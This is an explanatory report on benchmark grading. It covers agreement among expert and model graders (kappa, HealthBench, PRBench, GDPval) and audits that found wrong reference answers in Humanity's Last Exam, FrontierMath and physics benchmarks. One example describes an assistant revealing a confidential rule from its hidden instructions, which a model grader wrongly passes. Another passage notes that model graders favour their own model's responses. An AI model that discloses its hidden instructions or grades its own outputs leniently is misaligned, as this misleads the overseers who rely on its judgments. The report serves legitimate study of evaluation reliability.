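|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 83 | 7 |
| Grader A: not met | 7 | 3 |

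If both had handed out passes at random at the same 90% rate, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the criteria and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone therefore gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the graders used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low figure is fair here, because grader B failed only three of the ten criteria that grader A failed. If each grader had passed half the criteria and they had still agreed on 86%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, works for any number of graders, allows for missing grades and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

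In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models graded research plans and agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a plan was free of ethical problems, but kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were. Too few plans had ethical problems to show whether the models could recognise them, so the low kappa doesn't prove that the models were bad graders.

Some researchers therefore prefer a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%. This version would give the invented graders a score of 0.72 instead of 0.22. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) marked answers from five models and agreed on 80% to 89% of them, depending on the model. Ordinary kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the fixed-chance version from 0.60 to 0.78. Readers need to know which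 statistic was used and how many responses passed before they can interpret an agreement figure.

### Measured agreement

Agreement between the experts who compared GDPval deliverables averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgment as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so it is 0.5 when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Two people picking winners by coin toss would average 50%, so 71% is moderate agreement.

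Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, but part of the increase is due to chance. Two graders who each preferred the human's work 88% of the time would agree on 79% of comparisons even if their choices were unrelated. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa or alpha, which they consider less directly applicable to scores with a middle value. That is a weak reason to omit them, because both statistics have versions for ordered scales.

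Disagreement between graders affects an average less than it affects a single grading. With 1,980 gradings per model, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 1.1 percentage points if every grading were independent. Gradings of the same task are related, so the true standard error is larger, up to about 3.4 points. A ten-point gap between two models is therefore probably real, but a two-point gap may be due to chance. Averaging can't remove a preference that most graders share, such as one for attractive slides.

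HealthBench provides far more data. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench. OpenAI also had 186 of the physicians check the grading, using 34 criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments. They cover 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one criterion, and most cases had two graders.

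The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, for a raw agreement rate of 77.5%. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.37. OpenAI's HealthBench paper, as Borgohain and Mariathas quote it, reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. That range is lower than the raw rate, probably because the measure behind it gives rare failures as much weight as common passes.

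Lawyers and finance professionals agreed more closely on PRBench, a set of 1,100 tasks from Scale AI, than graders did on HealthBench. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) reports a kappa of 0.589 between two experts who graded responses to 101 tasks. Rubric writers were instructed to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, and a second expert edited each rubric, which may explain some of the difference.

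Experts also agreed with 93.9% of PRBench's criteria when asked whether each was valid. That question is much easier, because someone can accept a criterion they would never have thought of. In a 2026 study of business-school cases, people had to come up with the criteria themselves.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 615 questions from teaching cases and had models turn the instructors' solutions into rubrics. To check the method, three people with business-school grading experience each graded the same ten model answers, writing their own rubric for each one. They had the instructor's solution but hadn't yet seen the automated rubric or score.

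Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. That figure understates the difference because it compares only length. Two rubrics with ten criteria each count as identical even if they have nothing in common. Two people's scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points in 14 of 30 comparisons (46.7%). For one answer, the three scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

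The automated scores came within ten points of a human score in 12 of 30 comparisons (40%) and averaged 6.4 points higher. Their correlation with the human scores was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking. With so few comparisons, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75, and the difference between 12 and 14 matches is too small to mean anything. Patel and colleagues claim only that the automated scores move in the same direction as the human ones and can track relative progress.

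Graders in the business study could disagree about what a good answer should contain and about whether a particular answer contained it. PRBench's graders shared a rubric, so they could disagree only about the second. A shared rubric makes agreement look better partly because its author has already decided what a good answer should contain.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a grader misses a sentence or gets tired. The direct test is to have someone grade the same work twice, but no physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Those pathologists weren't necessarily careless, since a person can waver over a borderline case even when looking closely.

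A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians are not the main cause of disagreement in the HealthBench data. The grader's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and discarding the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to particular cases. That figure isn't a measure of disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for how good a response is, so it also includes differences in quality that both physicians noticed. Training, shorter sessions and planted tasks with known answers can reduce carelessness, but dismissing the strictest graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

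Vague criteria and missing information cause another kind of disagreement, because careful graders have to guess what the author meant. HealthBench used a separate group of judgments to sort conversations by the type of uncertainty they contained.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
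| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

If clearer conversations cut the last group's rate of disagreement to 13.2%, about 31% of all disagreements in this sample would disappear. Borgohain and Mariathas are more pessimistic because these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. A label is a poor guide to whether two physicians will disagree on a particular case, but clarifying a whole group of conversations could still prevent many disagreements.

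Differences between the 34 criteria also explained little of the disagreement, between 3.6% and 6.9%. But physicians had already endorsed those criteria, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement a really vague one would cause. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as those that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They also tried out several annotation teams, trained the best ones and clarified the guidelines. After this preparation, two independent groups agreed on 90.4% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.81.

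Tighter wording and training helped graders agree, but so did the choice of criteria. Peng and colleagues left out criteria that called for a subjective preference. A benchmark of legal advice that left out all such criteria would miss much of what clients pay for.

Graders can also understand a criterion in the same way and still disagree about whether the work meets it. Take the criterion that a letter must tell a client to give notice by 31 March 2027. If the letter says "by the end of March", one lawyer will pass it because the client can't misunderstand, and another will fail it because the year is missing. Scales with several grades create more places for this kind of disagreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long clinical answers, found that separating "agree" from "partially agree" added variability but nothing useful. The physicians in the German study reached an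 alpha of about 0.60 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.21 on how difficult a question was.

Training works well here, because the graders only need to adopt the same rule. At a German university, instructors score research proposals on 36 criteria. They clarified the definitions before the course began and discussed difficult cases in calibration sessions (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, *Exposía*, 2026). New instructors will get a recorded session and worked examples. Training can make graders more consistent, but they may all adopt a rule that is too strict or too lenient.

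The remaining disagreement is a real difference of professional opinion. Two experienced lawyers who know the law and the facts can still disagree about whether a client should settle or go to court. OpenAI's HealthBench researchers list differences in specialisation, risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree. Medicine had this problem long before chatbots. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies overall but on only 48% of the borderline ones. Better wording can't settle such differences, and training can only teach everyone to apply one side's view.

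A buyer can find out why its graders disagree. If graders change their minds when they see the same response weeks later, more explicit instructions are unlikely to be enough. If two graders agree after explaining their reasons, the criterion probably needs a clearer definition or threshold. If they understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the buyer has to choose one view or keep both.

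### What buyers do with split judgments

In adjudication, someone looks at the evidence again and makes a final decision. Peng and colleagues adjudicated every judgment on which their two groups differed. *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, applies adjudication to the rubrics themselves. Three or more physicians wrote the rubrics and repeatedly revised them over three phases. The benchmark has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), another medical benchmark.

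Even when the adjudicators agree with one another, other physicians may not share their view. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians who wrote their own responses scored 43.7 on the new benchmark, despite having unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. It's unclear from these scores whether the physicians missed important points or the rubrics reward a thoroughness that practising doctors consider unnecessary.

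A majority vote keeps any one grader from deciding the result alone. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The vote helps much less when graders tend to make the same mistakes, and it requires at least three people. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, so a majority vote could not settle most disagreements there. A third grader is expensive when grading is as slow as it is for GDPval.

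Buyers can also keep only the criteria that experts agree on. OpenAI did this for a version called HealthBench Consensus, which it labels "Validated by 2+ Physicians" in a chart. In the same chart, seven models scored between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full benchmark, but between 82.6% and 92.8% on the consensus version. Models already met most of the criteria that physicians agreed on, so those criteria did much less to separate good models from weaker ones.

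The remaining option is to publish the range of scores from different graders. A benchmark could report, for example, that a model passes 62% of criteria according to the strictest grader and 71% according to the most lenient. This takes little extra work once the gradings exist, but it makes rankings less clear, and a developer announcing a new model will usually prefer a single number.

### The case against forced consensus

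Some researchers argue that evaluations should record disagreement among experts instead of reducing it to a single answer. If two physicians prefer to wait and one prefers to treat immediately, a majority vote counts the third physician's judgment as an error. A model that recommends immediate treatment then receives the same mark as one that gets the illness wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping all the physicians' marks, so that readers can tell whether a model made a mistake or gave the minority's answer.

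One reply is that a developer needs a rule for choosing between two versions of a model. Many disagreements also don't reflect a difference of principle. If two physicians disagree because the conversation leaves out the patient's age, adding the age doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. The HealthBench figures partly support this reply, since genuine medical ambiguity hardly raised disagreement. Physicians may find it easy to agree that a response should express uncertainty, even when they would treat the patient differently.

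However, that evidence comes from criteria on which physicians had already reached a consensus, so questions that divide the profession were unlikely to be included. The objection is right about those questions. A sensible compromise is to adjudicate disagreements about facts or unclear wording, and to keep the differing grades when experts understand each other and still disagree. Anyone reporting a score for legal or medical advice should then state how much of it rests on contested criteria.

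### Can a model replace the expert grader?

Most benchmarks with rubrics use a model grader, because experts would take too long to grade thousands of criteria for each model tested. To check a model grader, researchers have it and experts grade the same responses. They then compare how closely the grader agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other.

By that test, model graders often do about as well as people. On PRBench, GPT-4.1's average kappa with the experts was 0.605, slightly above the 0.589 between the experts themselves, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.535. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, a Qwen model agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews published studies and gives a median kappa of 0.78 across the ten that reported one. Agreement tended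 to be higher when models checked facts against a record than when they graded subjective matters such as counselling.

The model OpenAI trained to grade GDPval work agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. This figure leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the model couldn't grade reliably for reasons such as having no internet access. The grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own responses, since the grader was based on GPT-5.

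However, a model grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose two experts each grade 85% of criteria correctly and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 74.5% of the criteria. A model that is also right 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes of its own, will agree with each expert at the same rate. So will a model that is right only 74.5% of the time but repeats half of each expert's mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement. A model that learned from experts' gradings is likely to share some of their mistakes.

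A model can also agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated responses on three qualities. On one, which the study calls "Endorse", the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40, while two models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. The study warns against concluding that the models were better judges. Averaging cancels out some of each expert's quirks, so the average is easier to agree with than either expert's own ratings.

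Overall agreement rates can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with symptoms of psychosis, compared three model graders with a human consensus. Their overall kappas were between 0.56 and 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Someone who relied on the overall figure might use a grader that was unreliable on the criterion they cared about.

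### How well models check rubrics

Peng and colleagues tested how well 18 models judge whether a piece of AI-written work meets a given criterion. They gave the models 2,458 problems, each with one piece of work and one criterion, and compared the verdicts with adjudicated human labels. They scored each model by averaging the share of met criteria it marked as met and the share of unmet criteria it marked as unmet, so a model that marks everything as met scores only 50%.

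On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, and the human annotators' labels averaged 94.5%. On records of coding agents at work, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for the humans. These records averaged about 49,000 tokens (short pieces of text), seven times as long as the reports, and the relevant evidence was often scattered through them. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because their labels were the starting point for the final ones. Newer models will probably do better.

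The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different mistakes. The overlap between two models' errors averaged only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more lenient and Claude was the strict one.

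Model graders commonly erred by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or by adding demands that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. In one condensed example, the criterion is that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to print a secret key but tells the user about the confidential rule that forbids it. The model grader passes the response because the assistant protected the key.

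Results also depend on how a benchmark's owner runs the grader. When Peng and colleagues asked models to judge four or five criteria at once, every model they tried did worse on the coding records, often by more than ten points. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

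### Different graders, different scores

Two graders can agree with experts equally well and still give a model very different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that builds medical models, tested Gemma-4-31B as a grader on the HealthBench judgments. Gemma's agreement with the physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. Yet Gemma scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's own grader did on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard version and 6.4 points lower on the consensus version. No single correction can remove these differences, so the project compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

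Graders agree more on rankings than on scores. Patel and colleagues had three model graders mark the answers to all 615 business questions, and each grader ranked the three tested models in the same order overall. The graders produced identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions, but those differences averaged out over the full set.

A benchmark's owner who needs accurate scores as well as rankings can adjust the grader to match a particular group of experts. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 marks that 11 physicians gave in seven studies. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only about 30% of the time. The average scores the models gave ranged from 57% to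 74%. Combining all three models produced 44% agreement, well below Gemini alone.

Buckley and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, PrecepTron, on a few examples of physicians' marking. For the diagnostic cases, training on 93 marked responses raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Putting some marked examples in the instructions didn't reliably help. Training could also preserve some of the variety that consensus removes, because a hospital could train one grader on specialists' marks and another on generalists', then compare the scores.

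A grader trained this way learns the experts' standards as well as their knowledge. PrecepTron gave a high mark to one borderline diagnosis that GPT-5 made from no more than the first 50 tokens of a case. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the physicians whose marking it learned to reproduce were also lenient.

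## How many expert-written answers turn out to be wrong, and why?

Two graders can agree on every response and still mark good work as wrong if they both rely on a faulty reference answer. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found faults in roughly a fifth to three fifths of the expert-written questions in the hardest academic benchmarks, depending on the subject and on what the auditors counted as a fault. This evidence comes from science and mathematics, where an auditor can often prove an answer wrong, so the figures don't apply directly to tests of legal or financial work.

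### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at graduate level or above, about 41% of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the vendor Scale AI ran the project, and nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Each question is multiple-choice or has a short answer, so that a model can grade responses, and comes with its author's explanation of the solution.

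The organisers' paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how they chose the questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition. Reviewers and organisers cut these to 6,000 candidates, then to the 2,500 public questions and a private held-out set.

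A question could pass the filter because it was too hard for the models or because the contributor's answer was wrong, and reviewers had to work out which. The reviewers all had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round before organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice. But according to the organisers' preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to verify an author's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. That is usually enough time for a specialist to judge whether a question is clear and belongs in the exam, though checking the answer to a research-level problem often takes far longer.

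### The dispute over chemistry and biology

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used those tools and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. It blamed the reward for writing questions that models got wrong, which it thought had encouraged trick questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

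One of the questions it criticised asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Published surveys of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong.

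Other cases are less clear. According to one reference answer, a single-dose ampoule remains usable for one hour after opening in a sterile environment. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampoules to be used at once, and an independent expert agreed. The question's author had evidently read the same standard differently.

A conflict with published research doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because the research may be mistaken or divided. FutureHouse also had something to gain from showing that its literature tools could find errors in a famous exam. The organisers responded to the criticism by commissioning another review of biology, chemistry and health questions. In a revised preprint, Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The share rose to 25%, the bottom of FutureHouse's range,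 if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The number of experts who have to object therefore explains most of the gap between the review's estimate and FutureHouse's.

The organisers compared their 18% with the ordinary rate of disagreement among physicians on complex cases. This defence would be reasonable for a test of medical judgment, but the exam's rules required every question to have one unambiguous answer that specialists accept. A question whose answer experts dispute fails that requirement, even if its author is right.

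### A repair of the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. First, outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models tried to solve the questions, with eight attempts each. Alibaba's reviewers then decided which questions could stay unchanged. Next, two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested more, and the reviewers chose or combined the proposals.

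Zhai and colleagues kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that they repaired or left uncertain can't all be counted as wrong, because they kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. Some of the repairs affect only the explanation, which isn't used in grading. "Uncertain" often means that the available specialists couldn't settle the matter, especially in physics, engineering and the humanities.

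The scores give a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues report separate results for the questions whose wording or answer they changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 points on those questions and 7.78 points on the whole text-only exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 7.78/29.94, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect a score, plus any faulty ones among the uncertain questions.

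| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
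| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek's was 11.5. The models stayed in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen were no longer tied, but the gaps between their scores changed. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, so the original scores had overstated it.

Faults in the answer field were usually wrong answers rather than incomplete or badly formatted ones. Wrong answers made up about 70% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. One medical answer gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage causing complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. Faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% of them were notation or formatting errors that changed the question's meaning.

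Some corrections are debatable. One question concerns a method of speeding up a language model, in which a smaller model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to say how often the main model accepts the drafts if it also writes them. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because drafting and checking produce tiny rounding differences on a graphics chip. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had seen the method run might defend the original.

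The method may also have raised scores. The models that proposed repairs had access to earlier models' answers, so some repaired reference answers may reflect answers that models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Alibaba also had its own model, Qwen, in the comparison, though Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was not unusual.

### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

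FrontierMath went through more serious review than Humanity's Last Exam but turned out no better. Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to build this set of original mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which owns many of them. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. A program checks each answer, which is a large number or a complicated mathematical object so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

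The benchmark's announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then ordered second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. By October 2025, Epoch AI gave its original estimate of the error rate as 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. To be cautious, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed that 10% had errors, and concluded that another 20% or so were probably too hard for the models of that time.

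Those estimates were much too low. In a notice dated May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. That review, whose results came out on 12 June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The rate was 43% in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 38% in Tier 4, which contains research-level problems.

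The early reviewers must have missed most of the errors. If 42% of problems were faulty and reviewers caught every one, they would find at most one faulty problem in a random sample of 20 only about 0.03% of the time. The collection grew after those reviews, so the early problems may have been somewhat better, but that can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If the error rate was the same throughout, the second reviewers caught about one in eight faulty problems.

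A likely reason is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A reviewer who reads the author's argument can accept every step, including the wrong one. To discover the error, a mathematician may have to spend days solving the problem independently. By 2026, models could attempt such problems cheaply and repeatedly. If many attempts agree on an answer that differs from the author's, a mathematician knows to recheck that problem.

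Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026 that had different causes. In one problem, the checking program was wrong, so Epoch AI only had to regrade the old responses, and five versions of OpenAI's models turned out to have been right. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch AI had to run the better models again. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its high setting gained a point from each correction. Two problems are worth about four percentage points, since the private set has 48.

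Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had been correctly solving the problem as written, rather than the one the author intended.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the June findings as "small but critical errors" and reports higher scores for all models, with similar rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that three months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50% and 38% on the uncorrected problems. Part of that rise is real improvement, because Fable 5 is a newer model.

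Comparing one model's scores before and after the corrections would separate the two. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that takes its figures from secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4 and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is possible, though the corrections can't quite explain all of it. A score of 35% means about 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved them all afterwards, it would have had 29 right answers out of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%. It is unlikely to have solved all 12, so different settings or luck probably contributed several points.

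High scores on the new version are good evidence that few errors remain. If lucky guesses are this rare, and a model that has never seen the answers matches 88% of them, those matches confirm that about 88% of the reference answers are right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further corrections as of mid-November.

### Physics: sorting out whose mistake it was

When a response doesn't match the reference answer, the model may be wrong, the task may be faulty, or the grader may have rejected a correct response. Ansari, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, separated these causes on six benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Their auditors were faculty members and graduate researchers who took problems from their own areas where possible.

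Grader errors were the main problem where a program compared formulas. For example, one PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6·P/18. The program gave the response zero, even though the two are equal: multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second.

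Task errors ranged from arithmetic mistakes to missing information. The answer to one question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The question's author had derived the right expression but miscalculated its value, which is 2 − √2. A question in another benchmark offers three possible answers for how long an electron was in flight but gives no distance, speed or timing.

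Missing conventions are harder for an author to notice. A question in CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, asks for the lowest energy of a model of a magnetic material. Physicists write that model in two common ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The question doesn't specify which form to use, presumably because its author always used the same one and didn't think to mention it.

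| Benchmark | Questions audited | Task errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions scored, before → after | GPT-5.6 Sol's score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
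| UGPhysics | 22 failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

For the first four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had failed every one of up to five attempts at each audited question from HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and its only attempt at each one from PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Of the 250 failures, the auditors attributed 143 to the task, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. They then dropped the faulty questions and used a model grader to score GPT-5.6 Sol on the rest.

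### How much of the rise in physics scores is real?

GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% when the test was cut from 202 questions to 116, but the model didn't answer more questions correctly. It averaged about 95 right answers before the cut and about 91 after. The score rose because the model had failed nearly all of the 86 questions that were removed.

Dropping those questions would have raised the score whether or not they were faulty. If the auditors had randomly removed 86 of the questions the model failed, its roughly 95 right answers out of the remaining 116 would have given a score of 82%. The actual remaining set also favors this model, because the model had answered 104 of its 116 questions correctly at least once in the run used to choose questions for the audit. The evidence that the dropped questions were faulty therefore has to come from the auditors'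 judgments, not the new score.

Those judgments were good but not unanimous. Two reviewers independently classified 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on 71% of them, and a third review settled the rest. Many disagreements were about whether to blame the task or the grader, which makes little difference to the model's score. But in 13 of the 84 HLE-Physics cases with two reviewers, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. The main finding holds even if the third review wrongly blamed the question in all 13. Putting those questions back would make a test of 129 questions, and the model would score about 71% if it failed all 13.

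The reviewers could also see an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have biased them in the model's favor. Nobody checked the 252 questions the model passed. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because an answer can match a wrong reference answer or be graded too leniently. The audit could therefore raise scores but could hardly lower them.

The procedure also biases comparisons between models. The auditors removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, but faulty questions it had passed stayed in, and other models that failed them still lost points. On HLE-Physics, Claude Fable 5 was a quarter of a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol before the audit and three points behind afterwards. That gap may reflect how the auditors picked questions more than it reflects the models' ability in physics.

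CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, provides much cleaner evidence. The auditors examined every problem, regardless of the model's answer, and wrote down their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 problems, repaired 29 and removed one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from about 30 correct answers to about 43, so in this case the model did get credit for more questions. However, each problem had only one auditor, and adding a missing assumption can make a problem a little easier as well as clearer.

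On CritPt, the auditors had no access to the official reference answers, so they solved the problems themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against their answers on the 56 challenges they examined, with the questions' original wording. Its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Even if the model had failed the other 14 challenges, it would have scored 66% overall, so the difference in coverage can't explain the gap. Unless the auditors' own answers are wrong, the official answers or the official grader must be wrong in many cases, and only the benchmark's owners can compare the two sets of answers. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the CritPt problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model then scored 88.4%. A developer has an interest in finding that its model was right, but the two groups reached similar results with different models and different corrections.

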